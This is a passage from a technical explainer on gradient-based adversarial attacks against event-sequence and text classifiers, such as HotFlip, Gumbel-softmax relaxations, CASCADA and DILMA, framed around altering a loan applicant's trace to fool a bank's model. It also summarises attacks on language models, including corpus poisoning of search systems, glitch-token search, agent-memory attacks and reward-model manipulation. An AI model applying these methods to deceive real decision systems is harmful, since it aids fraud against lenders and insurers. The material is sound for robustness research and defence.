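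| Initial Review | (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Document Verification | (−0.6, 0.7) | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Enter Loan Application | (−1.8, 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.70 |

HotFlip chooses Document Verification. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to score all 19,950 single replacements in the 50-event sequence.

To make several replacements, HotFlip computes a new gradient after each one and adds up the estimates. It can do this greedily or with a beam search, which keeps the b best partial attacks at each step instead of one. With a beam of 10 and three replacements, HotFlip needs about 30 forward and backward passes on the 50-event sequence, while measuring the loss exactly for every option would take about 600,000 forward passes. HotFlip can also insert an event. This moves every later event along one place, so HotFlip treats the insertion as a chain of replacements. An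 insertion near the start of a long sequence therefore requires adding up dozens of estimates.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. Using a beam of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, they made it misclassify more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. Attacking a classifier that read whole words was much harder once they required each new word to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Event types are more like words than characters, because replacing a Credit Check changes what the trace records. Similar restrictions could therefore rule out most replacements in event sequences too.

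In their DILMA paper, Fursov and colleagues compare HotFlip with the embedding version of the fast gradient sign method. HotFlip scored higher in all seven comparisons, by margins of 0.04 to 0.65 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

HotFlip assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old event to the new one. Suppose the bank's model gives Tom's rejection a probability of 0.80, so the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.22. HotFlip predicts that Document Verification will raise the loss to 0.76 and lower the probability to 0.47, enough to change the prediction. With the invented figures in the table, the probability falls only to 0.74. HotFlip's second-ranked event, Enter Loan Application, lowers the probability to 0.40 and changes the prediction.

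Lei and colleagues explain that the error in the estimate can grow with the square of the distance between the embeddings, that even synonyms can be far apart, and that activation functions such as ReLU can change the slope abruptly along the way. For this reason, *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that trigger errors in language models, considers only nearby tokens. Doing the same here could exclude Enter Loan Application, the only one of the three replacements that works, because it is the farthest from Credit Check, at a distance of 1.8.

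The estimate also treats replacements as independent. An attacker who computes the gradient only once would pick the two positions with the highest scores and miss a pair like Tom's third and fourth events, which have little effect when replaced separately. Computing a new gradient after the first replacement helps only if that replacement was one of the pair.

An attacker can avoid some of these errors by using the gradient to make a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate on it. In Tom's example, testing the top two would be enough to find Enter Loan Application.

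### How well gradients rank replacements

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, checked how well the gradient ranks replacement words when attacking search systems with planted passages. It ranked the best word first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore useful for making a shortlist but poor at choosing a single replacement.

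Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the shortlist matters in *How Perturbations Propagate* by replacing up to 30% of the tokens in texts read by GPT-2, an early language model. They measured damage by the model's average loss per predicted token, which was 3.92 for the original texts.

| How the attack chose each replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.52 |
| The gradient's top choice | 8.91 |
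| The best of the gradient's top 100, after testing each | 11.65 |

The gradient's top choice did only slightly better than chance, and most of the attack's advantage came from testing the shortlist. The first two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the gradient attack rejected any replacement that didn't raise the loss and so may have changed fewer tokens. The gradient may also look worse here than it would against a classifier, because a replaced token is probably also one that GPT-2 has to predict, and the gradient with respect to the token's embedding doesn't account for that.

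*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among candidates from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, helpful replacements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew candidates from the language model's own predictions, they found many helpful replacements that the gradient had ranked low. The helpful replacements at the very bottom of the gradient's ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

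How much the gradient helps also depends on the model under attack. Su and colleagues compared HotFlip with a search that tested random candidates. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, HotFlip raised the success rate from 31% to 66% against one search model but only from 1.7% to 2.0% against another. At each step, HotFlip ran all 150 of its tests at one randomly chosen position. Su and colleagues' own method tested the top five candidates at each of 30 positions, and raised the success rate against the first model from 66% to 81%.

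### Using the gradient to choose positions

These measurements come from language models, which have far more tokens than most event logs have event types. With 400 event types, an attacker can test every alternative at one position in 399 model runs, so it doesn't need the gradient to rank them. The gradient is more useful for deciding which positions to test.

Lei and colleagues built an attack of this kind that finds the five words with the largest gradients and tests combinations of replacements for them. For a convolutional network, the table compares this attack with ordinary greedy search and a purely gradient-based attack, each allowed to replace up to 20% of the words.

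| Texts | Greedy search | Gradient only | Gradient for positions, tests for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The combined attack also took a fifth to a quarter as long as greedy search. Part of its advantage may be specific to this experiment. The network randomly switched off 5% of its units even while making predictions, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise hid the small gains greedy search makes by changing one word at a time.

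The method would also need changes for event data. Lei and colleagues allowed at most 15 alternatives for each word, so five positions had at most about a million combinations. With 400 event types, two positions have 160,000 combinations and three have 64 million.

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can estimate a gradient by testing nearby replacements. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) does this by replacing a word with several of its neighbours and measuring how much the loss changes each time. It adds up the directions towards those neighbours, giving more weight to those that raise the loss most per unit of distance, then moves the word's embedding in the combined direction and takes the nearest real word. The attacker still needs a set of embeddings, but they don't have to be the target model's own.

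Gradients can also be misleading by design. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) alters a sentiment classifier so that its gradients point to the first word of the input, whether or not that word matters. HotFlip then usually wastes its first replacement on that word. One replacement was enough for 31.7% of inputs against the original classifier, but a similar share, 31.4%, needed two against the altered one. If HotFlip fails against a model, also running a greedy search can show whether the model is robust or its gradients are uninformative.

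## Making the choice of an event differentiable

HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement from the gradient at the current event, and this estimate can be inaccurate for events far from it. An attacker can instead put a blend of several events at one position and change the proportions a little at a time, recomputing the gradient at each step and picking a real event only at the end. This is a relaxation, because it widens a discrete choice into a continuous set that contains the original options. The usual relaxation for event types is the Gumbel-softmax.

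### From probabilities to a blend

Suppose the attacker wants to replace Tom's fourth event. They give each activity a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose the attacker's scores give Credit Check a probability of 0.6, Document Verification 0.3 and Initial Review 0.1. The attacker wants scores that make the expected loss as high as possible. For one position, they could compute this expectation exactly by running the model once per activity. But a sequence of 50 events with 400 possible types has 400⁵⁰ versions, which is too many to run, so they have to sample. Sampling blocks the gradient because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the sampled activity the same.

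Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, get around this by separating the randomness from the probabilities. For each activity, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u), which is called Gumbel noise. The activity with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ is then a correct random draw, so Credit Check wins 60% of the time. Picking the largest value still gives no useful gradient, so they replace that step with another softmax:

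yⱼ = exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest value dominates. If the random numbers for the three activities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the sums log pⱼ + gⱼ are −0.99, 1.05 and −1.94. Document Verification has the largest sum, so it is selected, and at τ = 1 the weights are 0.11, 0.85 and 0.04.

The last step multiplies each activity's embedding by its weight and adds the results. The target model receives this blended embedding in place of a real one. Every step from the scores to the loss is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust the scores.

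### Temperature

The effect of temperature is easiest to see without the noise. The formula then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The table also shows the blended embedding, using the positions from the earlier example: Credit Check at (1.0, 0.2), Document Verification at (0.4, 0.9) and Initial Review at (0.9, 0.6).

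| Temperature | Credit Check | Document Verification | Initial Review | Blended embedding | Nearest real activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | (0.88, 0.35) | Credit Check |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.81, 0.45) | Initial Review |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | (0.78, 0.51) | Initial Review |

At temperatures of 1 and 2, the blend is closest to Initial Review, the activity with the smallest weight, because Initial Review lies between the other two. A low temperature avoids this by keeping the blend near the activity with the largest weight.

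A low temperature also makes the gradient less useful. When an activity's score rises, its weight y rises at a rate of y(1 − y)/τ. Without noise, Credit Check's rate is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 but about 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1, where its weight is 0.999. With noise, the top two scores are occasionally almost equal, and the rate for those activities at a temperature of 0.1 is then about 2.5. Most draws therefore give almost no gradient, and a few give a very large one. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, stopping above zero.

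### Real events forwards, soft gradients backwards

The straight-through estimator gives the model the real event with the largest weight, instead of a blend, and computes the gradient as if the weights had been the soft ones. In the draw above, the model would receive Document Verification, (0, 1, 0), while the gradient would pass through (0.11, 0.85, 0.04). *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) points out that with this estimator, temperature has no effect on the forward pass but still changes the gradient.

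This gradient is biased, meaning that even its average over many draws differs from the true gradient of the expected loss. The true gradient depends on the differences in loss between pairs of real events. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that the basic straight-through estimator, with a temperature of 1 and no noise in the backward pass, in effect replaces each difference with HotFlip's estimate, which is based on the slope at the current event. The estimator therefore makes the same kind of error as HotFlip, such as overrating Document Verification in Tom's example. The attack can recover through repeated sampling, because once a draw puts Document Verification in the trace, the next slope is computed at that event.

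A newer estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at the two events. The slope at Credit Check predicts that Enter Loan Application will raise the loss by 0.42, but the actual rise is 0.70. If the slope at Enter Loan Application implied a rise of 0.98, the average would be the correct 0.70. ReinMax has less bias than straight-through but more noise. In one of Wang and Bui's tests, its gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7. Their own variants reduce the noise and outperform ReinMax at training autoencoders, but they did not try these variants in attacks.

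### The Gumbel attack

The Gumbel attack of 2018 uses the relaxation to train two networks that can then attack any number of texts. The first gives each position a probability of being worth changing. During training, Yang and colleagues draw k relaxed choices of position and blend each word with a neutral placeholder according to the position's weight. If a position has a weight of 0.7, the target model receives 30% of the original word's embedding and 70% of the placeholder's. The second network gives each possible replacement a probability, and the target model receives a weighted mix of their embeddings. Both networks learn to change the target model's prediction, at a fixed temperature of 0.5.

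Once trained, the networks don't need access to the target model. The attack replaces the words at the k highest-ranked positions with the highest-ranked word for each position. This made it the fastest method Yang and colleagues compared, even counting training time. It was much weaker than their Greedy Attack on film reviews. On a classifier that read news one character at a time, changing ten characters lowered agreement with the original predictions by 46%.

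Like the Greedy Attack, the Gumbel attack chooses positions by masking, so it can overlook the same kinds of events. The attacker also has to fix the number of changes before training. For the film reviews, Yang and colleagues restricted the Gumbel attack's replacements to the 500 most frequent words, while the Greedy Attack could use any word with a similar embedding. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation.

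### Optimising a distribution over sequences

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) optimises a separate set of probabilities for each text instead of training a network. The attack has one score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A sequence of 50 events, with 400 possible event types, would need 20,000 scores.

At the start, the original token at each position has a score of 12 or 15 and every other token has a score of 0. With 400 event types and a score of 12, the original event would have a probability of 99.8%, and about 88% of sampled 50-event sequences would be unchanged. The attack then takes 100 gradient steps, each based on ten Gumbel-softmax samples, to minimise

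E[ max(φ_y − maxₖ≠ᵧ φₖ + κ, 0) ] + λ₁ · (unlikelihood) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

Here φₖ is the target model's raw score for class k, and y is the correct class. The first term reaches zero once a wrong class outscores y by κ. The second term measures how unlikely the text is under a language model, and the third measures how much its meaning differs from the original. An attacker working on event logs would need other penalties. One simple option is the expected number of replacements, which is the sum over positions of one minus the original event's probability.

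Each sample can change several events at once, so the attack can in principle find pairs that greedy search misses. In Tom's earlier example, replacing the third event adds 2 percentage points to his chance of acceptance if the fourth is left unchanged, but 59 if the attacker replaces the fourth too. Let q be the probability that a sample replaces the fourth event. The expected gain from also replacing the third is then 59q + 2(1 − q) percentage points. This exceeds the 10 points from replacing the second event when q is above 0.14. At the start q is close to zero, so the gradient favours the second event, just as greedy search does.

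After optimising the distribution, Guo and colleagues sampled real texts from it until one misled the model or they had drawn 100. In a second experiment, they optimised the distribution on the language model GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 samples on another model, BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy and the result for BERT-Attack, an earlier method that searches for replacement words.

| Texts | No attack | Optimised on BERT | Optimised on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
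|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 11.4% |

On Yelp reviews, the GPT-2 version of the attack, which had no access to BERT's parameters, did better than the version that had access. But the GPT-2 version had ten times as many attempts and changed the texts more, by the paper's similarity measure.

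Repeated sampling makes the attack look more reliable than any single sample is. If each sample has a 5% chance of misleading the model, at least one of 100 succeeds 99.4% of the time. The low success rate per sample matters little to an attacker who can test samples privately, but someone who has to submit each attempt to a bank as a new loan application probably can't make 100 of them.

The changes were also easy to spot. People who saw an original review and an altered one for up to ten seconds picked out the altered one 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The method is also limited to replacing tokens. Adding a "null" event type, meaning no event occurs, can extend it to insertions, but reordering needs a different relaxation called a soft permutation matrix.

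Later work reuses the blended embeddings for other purposes. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) drops the Gumbel noise because it uses the blends to measure how sensitive a model is, not to generate attacks. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimises blends of tokens to raise the scores given by models that grade reasoning step by step. With 100 added tokens, one model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, but another's fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

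### The discretisation gap

A blend can mislead the model even when none of the likely real events does. Suppose the bank's model would accept Tom if his fourth event were an Initial Review, but not if it were a Credit Check or Document Verification. At a temperature of 1, the noise-free blend in the table lies closest to Initial Review, so the model might well accept him. Converting the blend to its most probable activity gives Credit Check, the original event, so the attack fails. This loss of strength is called the discretisation gap. Sampling would help, because one draw in ten gives Initial Review.

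The target model never saw blends in training, so its predictions for them may not make sense. Jang and colleagues had an easier task because they trained their networks on blends, which let the networks adapt to them before being tested on discrete values. An attacker can't retrain the target model in this way.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a bound on the gap for attacks that round their solution to whole numbers. If w is the relaxed solution, ŵ the rounded one and F the quantity the attacker is minimising, then

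F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w) · (ŵ − w) + (ξ/2) · ‖ŵ − w‖²

where ξ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The squared distance in the last term shows why temperature matters. Converting Tom's blend to a pure Credit Check gives a squared distance of 0.43 at a temperature of 2 and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.5, so the last term is about five times smaller. The bound doesn't apply to networks whose gradient changes abruptly, as it can with ReLU activations.

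Finding the best real sequence is also hard in general. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, shows that the continuous version of its problem is tractable within any region where a ReLU network is linear, but the version with real tokens is NP-hard. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that, in practice, converting its optimised embedding to real tokens often moved it too far for the attack to work.

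### Rounding event-camera data

Event cameras provide some of the clearest measurements of the gap. Each pixel emits an event when its brightness changes by more than a threshold. The event has a position, a time and a polarity, which is +1 for brighter and −1 for darker. Spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses, often process these events.

In *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, Yao, Zhao and Gu let each event take the value −1, 0 or +1, where 0 deletes it. They also add empty positions where the attack can create events, copying these positions from a recording of the class they want the model to predict. The attack uses Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator, so the model always receives discrete values. For comparison, they ran a soft version that keeps the continuous values. The table shows how often each version made the model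 predict the chosen class.

| Recordings | SEW ResNet-34, soft | SEW ResNet-34, real events | Spiking ResNet-18, soft | Spiking ResNet-18, real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 97% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DVS gesture (hand movements) | 100% | 87% | 100% | 62% |
| N-MNIST (digits) | 100% | 53% | 100% | 79% |

Attacks that must use real events do 13 to 47 percentage points worse than those that need not. The two versions are separate attacks rather than a single solution measured before and after conversion to real events, so the difference includes the effect of the biased gradient as well as any loss from rounding.

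Rounding can erase a change or exaggerate it. If an attack adds 0.4 of an event at each of ten empty positions, the model receives four events' worth of change, but rounding removes all of it. If the attack adds 0.6 at each position, rounding turns six events' worth of change into ten. An earlier attack, SpikeFool, rounds its intermediate results and uses a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. In tests by Yao and colleagues on recordings converted to frames of zeros and ones, SpikeFool succeeded 13% to 40% of the time, compared with 87% to 98% for their own attack. They attribute SpikeFool's lower success rate to gradients that vanished during the attack.

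These results are hard to reconcile with *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which describes existing gradient-based attacks as ineffective on binary frames. That paper's emphasis on very sparse changes may explain part of the disagreement.

Rounding did much better in another comparison, in the appendix to Yao and colleagues' paper. They test projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within a limit, and round the events after every step. The "robust" models in this comparison have some protection against attacks.

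| Recordings and model | Soft Gumbel-softmax | Gradient steps with rounding | Gumbel-softmax with real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-Caltech101, ordinary | 74% | 64% | 59% |
| N-Caltech101, robust | 58% | 56% | 38% |
| DVS gesture, ordinary | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| DVS gesture, robust | 53% | 53% | 47% |

The paper emphasises that its soft version outperforms the rounded attack, but no camera could produce the soft version's values. Among the attacks that use real events, rounding won all four comparisons. Gumbel-softmax is therefore not necessarily better, and anyone proposing an attack based on it should include rounding as a baseline.

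The settings also strongly affect the success rate. On CIFAR10-DVS with SEW ResNet-34, fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 10 all gave success rates between 39% and 44%. Lowering the temperature during the attack gave 72% with the best setting (the figure in the first table), but only 44% to 54% with the other three. On N-MNIST with the same network, using 40 noisy samples per step instead of 10 raised the success rate from 27% to 53%. More samples give a steadier gradient, but they also give the attack four times as many chances to succeed at each step, because it stops as soon as any sample succeeds.

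### Narrowing the gap

Recent attacks are designed to keep the optimisation close to valid inputs throughout. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) uses Gumbel-softmax to give each position in a recording a probability of being flipped. Initially, a probability above 0.5 adds a spike where there was none or removes an existing one. The network receives only real spikes, and the attack returns the real input with the lowest loss it found. This avoids a final conversion that could weaken the attack, although the gradient is still biased.

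An input made of real events can still break other rules. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves existing spikes in time without adding or deleting any. It keeps a probability for each possible new time and computes the gradient using the resulting blend. Before every forward pass, it converts the blend into a valid schedule in which no two spikes from the same source overlap and the total change stays within the budget. A penalty on putting too many spikes in one time slot brings the blend closer to the schedule the model receives. On DVS gesture, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes.

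Judging every candidate by its real values has a drawback, because many different soft solutions round to the same real one and get the same loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks models that convert images into discrete codes. With a straight-through estimator, measuring the damage before or after the conversion gave the same gradients but different losses for selecting the strongest attack. Measuring before the conversion worked better in nearly all cases. These attacks change a continuous image, so the result may not carry over to attacks that have to output real events.

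Other ideas come from logic gate networks, in which each unit learns a blend of simple logical operations but must use only one of them after training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the gap in these networks by combining Gumbel noise with a straight-through estimator. It attributes this to the noise favouring solutions that still work after small disturbances, such as rounding. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) fixes the choices in stages, based on how much each is likely to affect task performance. An attacker could similarly fix one event in a sequence at a time and optimise the rest around it. If fixing the third event as a Credit Check weakened the attack, the remaining events could still change to compensate, which isn't possible when the attacker rounds them all at the end.

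## Learned stand-ins for the classifier and the edit distance

Gumbel-softmax makes the choice of an event differentiable, but the attacker also needs a differentiable objective, which usually measures how badly the model errs and how much the sequence has changed. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient of the model's error, and edit distance, the usual measure of change, has no useful gradient. In two attacks from 2020, CASCADA and DILMA, Fursov and colleagues use one neural network as a substitute for the target model and another to estimate edit distance.

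### Searching an embedded space

CASCADA searches among vectors instead of sequences. An encoder converts a sequence into a vector z, and a decoder converts z back into a sequence. Fursov and colleagues train the two together by swapping, deleting, replacing and inserting random events, then having the networks restore the original. The attack has four steps:

1. Encode the original sequence as z₀.
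2. Move to a new vector, up to 100 times.
3. Decode each vector into a real sequence.
4. Among the sequences that change the prediction, keep the one with the fewest edits.

The simplest way to move is to add random noise to z₀. A guided random search instead moves from the last accepted vector and accepts the next one with probability

α = exp(−w/σ₁ − [c = c₀]/σ₂)

Here w is the number of edits in the decoded sequence, the bracket is 1 if the predicted class is unchanged, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how much each term matters. If σ₁ is 2 and σ₂ is 1, a sequence with two edits has a 37% chance of acceptance if it changes the prediction and a 14% chance if it doesn't.

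Both random methods have to decode a sequence at every step. CASCADA avoids this by using gradient descent to minimise

C(z) + λ · D(z, z₀)

where C is the substitute's probability for the correct class, D is the learned distance and λ sets the balance between them. Both networks read vectors, so the attacker can decode all the candidates at the end. But the target model reads the decoded sequence, not z. Many vectors can decode to the same sequence, so the objective can improve without a single event changing.

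Fursov and colleagues tested the attacks on a logistic regression that took weighted counts of events as input, and used an LSTM as its substitute. The table compares CASCADA with HotFlip. "Changed" is the normalised word error rate.

| Data | HotFlip: accuracy drop | HotFlip: changed | CASCADA: accuracy drop | CASCADA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.26 | 10% | 0.32 | 20% |
| News | 0.67 | 22% | 0.62 | 39% |
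| Health insurance | 0.92 | 46% | 0.26 | 49% |

HotFlip did more damage with fewer edits on two of the three datasets. CASCADA's sequences were more ordinary on all three, with a log perplexity of 4.28 against 6.75 on the insurance data. HotFlip's drop of 0.92 on the insurance data is also weak evidence that it would help a fraudster. Only 1.5% of those cases are fraud, so if the attacked cases had the same mix, HotFlip mostly made honest claims look fraudulent, which is the opposite of what a fraudster wants.

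The encoder also receives a list of permitted operations, such as "only add events". On the news data, limiting CASCADA to one operation barely affected the accuracy drop but raised the share changed from 39% to about 50%. But these limits may not be strict. The version limited to swaps still lowered accuracy by 0.61, even though swapping words doesn't change how often each one occurs, so either the logistic regression also counted word combinations or the decoder did more than swap.

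In the DILMA paper, Fursov and colleagues argue that models that compress a whole sequence into one fixed-length vector are inaccurate for long and complex sequences. CASCADA's decoder has an attention mechanism, which should ease the problem, but a move in the embedded space can still change several words at once. For example, the headline "tunisian president ben ali reelected" became "bayern hat toshiba got reelected".

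### Adjusting a language model for one sequence

DILMA (Differentiable Language Model Attack) uses a masked language model as its generator instead of relying on a single vector. This network learns to fill in hidden or corrupted events from the events around them. Fursov and colleagues use a small four-layer Transformer. During training, they hide about half the events in each sequence and replace another tenth with random ones. Given a complete sequence, the trained model outputs a probability for every event type at every position.

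To attack Tom's trace, DILMA repeats these steps:

1. Run the trace through the language model to get the probabilities.
2. Draw a new trace from them, using the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax.
3. Score the new trace with the substitute classifier and the learned distance.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss and update the language model's weights.
5. Generate one or more candidate traces from the updated model.

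The attack on Sarah's trace would start again from the original weights. Fursov and colleagues found that updating only the last layers worked better than updating the whole model. Guo and colleagues' gradient-based attack adjusts a separate score for each event type at each position, but DILMA adjusts weights that all positions share. A weight change that makes Document Verification more likely as Tom's fourth event can therefore also affect his second and third.

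The loss is

L = β · (1 − D(x′, x))² − log(1 − C(x′))

where x is the original sequence, x′ the new one, D the estimated number of edits and C the substitute's probability for the correct class. The second term falls as the substitute becomes less confident in the correct answer. The first is zero when the estimate is exactly one edit, and it penalises an unchanged sequence as much as one with two edits. The coefficient β sets the weight of the first term.

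Suppose the substitute gives Tom's rejection a probability of 0.80, β is 1 and the distance estimates are exact. The table shows the loss for four possible traces, using invented probabilities.

| Edits | Probability of rejection | Distance term | Classifier term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.61 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.11 | 4.11 |

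The trace with three edits misleads the substitute most, but it has a higher loss than Tom's original. The classifier term can outweigh the edit-distance penalty when the substitute is very confident. At a probability of 0.999, the original's classifier term would be 6.9. Fursov and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset, from values between 0.5 and 10.

After the last step, DILMA keeps the candidate with the smallest true edit distance among those that mislead the substitute. If none do, it keeps the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class. DILMA therefore uses the learned distance only to guide the search, not to select the final sequence.

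### Teaching a network to count edits

The learned distance comes from work on misspelled names. In *Zeroshot Multimodal Named Entity Disambiguation for Noisy Social Media Posts*, Moon, Neves and Carvalho (2018) wanted to match spellings such as "juuustin" in Snapchat captions to the right person. They created millions of string pairs by adding, deleting and replacing characters, then trained a network called Deep Levenshtein to predict how similar the strings in each pair were.

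DILMA's version predicts the number of edits between two event sequences. A single encoder converts the two sequences into vectors z and z′. The network joins z, z′ and the absolute difference |z − z′|, and a final layer converts the result into an estimate. Fursov and colleagues train the network on about two million pairs to minimise the squared error between its estimate and the true edit distance. Some pairs consist of a real sequence and a corrupted copy, and others of two unrelated sequences, so that the network also learns to estimate large distances.

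An attacker trains a network to approximate edit distance because they need its gradient, not to save time. Comparing two sequences of ten events exactly takes a table of only about a hundred entries, and *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) cites a new OpenAI method that approximates the distance between long sequences in almost linear time.

Estimates of edit distance can be poor for the small changes that matter most. The CASCADA paper reports an average error of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means completely different. Its payment sequences average about ten events, so that error is about 1.5 edits, more than the single edit an ideal attack makes.

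The printed formula in the CASCADA paper has another problem. It estimates distance as

D = ½ · (cos(u, v) + 1)

where u and v are the network's vectors for the two sequences and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. For identical sequences the cosine is 1, so the estimated distance is 1, the maximum. Moon and colleagues use the same expression for similarity, where 1 is the right answer. The formula is probably a misprint, because a network trained to match it to distances could hardly reach an average error as low as 0.15. Software that followed it literally would push the search away from the original sequence.

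DILMA's version doesn't have this flaw, but its design doesn't guarantee that the estimate is zero for identical sequences or the same when the two sequences are swapped. It follows the design in *Convolutional Embedding for Edit Distance* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2020), but that paper avoids both problems by using the straight-line distance between two vectors. The paper's estimates had an average relative error of 9% to 40% across five collections of strings. The average string length in those collections ranged from 106 to 5,000 characters, so the figures may not apply to sequences of ten payments.

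*DoDo-Code* (2023), a study of error-correcting codes, notes that a truncated edit distance is easier for a network to learn than the full one. An attacker could use a truncated distance, since an attack would only need to distinguish one, two and three edits and could treat everything above that as "too many". DILMA's training instead includes unrelated pairs. An error of two edits on one of these pairs adds sixteen times as much to the loss as an error of half an edit on a close pair, so the network has less reason to get small distances exactly right.

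### Distances that need no training

DILMA may not need a learned distance. Its language model outputs one event for each position, so the attack can replace events but can't insert or delete them. The attacker could count replacements by adding up, over all positions, one minus the weight on the original event. This count is differentiable and exact for real sequences. It differs from edit distance only when shifting events takes fewer edits than replacing them. For example, turning A, B, C, D into B, C, D, A takes four replacements but only two edits, deleting A from the start and inserting it at the end.

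For attacks that do insert and delete, Ofitserov, Tsvetkov and Nazarov (2019), in *Soft edit distance for differentiable comparison of symbolic sequences*, give a formula. Ordinary edit distance takes the cheapest way to line up two sequences. Their soft version averages over all the ways, giving cheap ones more weight:

SED = Σ R · exp(τR) / Σ exp(τR)

R is the distance given by one alignment of the sequences, and τ is a negative number. The more negative τ is, the more the alignment with the smallest R dominates the result. The formula also accepts blends of events, so an attacker can combine it with Gumbel-softmax.

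The one-event sequence Credit Check can be turned into Initial Review by a replacement, which costs 1, or by a deletion and an insertion, which together cost 2. With τ = −1, the weights of these two options are 0.37 and 0.14, and the soft distance is 1.27. With τ = −4, the soft distance is 1.02, close to the true distance of 1. In tests on random DNA strings of up to 20 letters, the soft distance explained 49% of the variation in true edit distance at τ = −1 and 99% at τ = −4.

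The soft distance between two identical sequences isn't zero either. For two Credit Checks it is 0.24 at τ = −1, because the average includes the unnecessary option of deleting one and inserting the other. Ofitserov and colleagues correct this by subtracting the average of the two sequences' self-distances. In the example, this lowers the distance between Credit Check and Initial Review from 1.27 to 1.03.

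### Where HotFlip and plain sampling win

Fursov and colleagues tested DILMA on four text datasets and three event-sequence datasets. The target was a bidirectional GRU, and the substitute was a convolutional network with filters three and five events wide.

| Data | Classes | Average length | Training sequences | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 4 | 6.6 | 120,000 | 87% | 86% |
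| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 8.8 | 5,452 | 85% | 85% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 8.6 | 76,961 | 82% | 80% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 2 | 18.4 | 9,595 | 76% | 70% |
| Health insurance fraud | 2 | 5.8 | 314,724 | 99% | 98% |
| Payments, age group | 4 | 9.0 | 2,649,496 | 46% | 45% |
| Payments, gender | 2 | 10.3 | 256,325 | 68% | 67% |

The target trained on all of the training data and the substitute on half of it, so a real attacker would need half of the bank's labelled records. This assumption is even more generous to the attacker than the one in the payments study, where the substitute trained on separate data.

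Similar accuracy also doesn't show that two models make similar predictions. On the age data, the target is right for 46% of clients and the substitute for 45%, but in principle they could be right about entirely different clients. On the insurance data, fraud is so rare that the substitute's 98% accuracy is weak evidence that it recognises fraud.

The comparison also includes SamplingFool, which uses DILMA's language model without adjusting it. SamplingFool samples new sequences from the model's probabilities at a chosen temperature, without using gradients or a learned distance. Each sample replaces some events with others that are plausible in context, which sometimes changes the prediction by chance.

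The table gives the normalised accuracy drop before any defence, using the version that divides by the number of edits. "Sampled DILMA" draws its candidates at random from the adjusted model, while ordinary DILMA takes the most probable event at each position.

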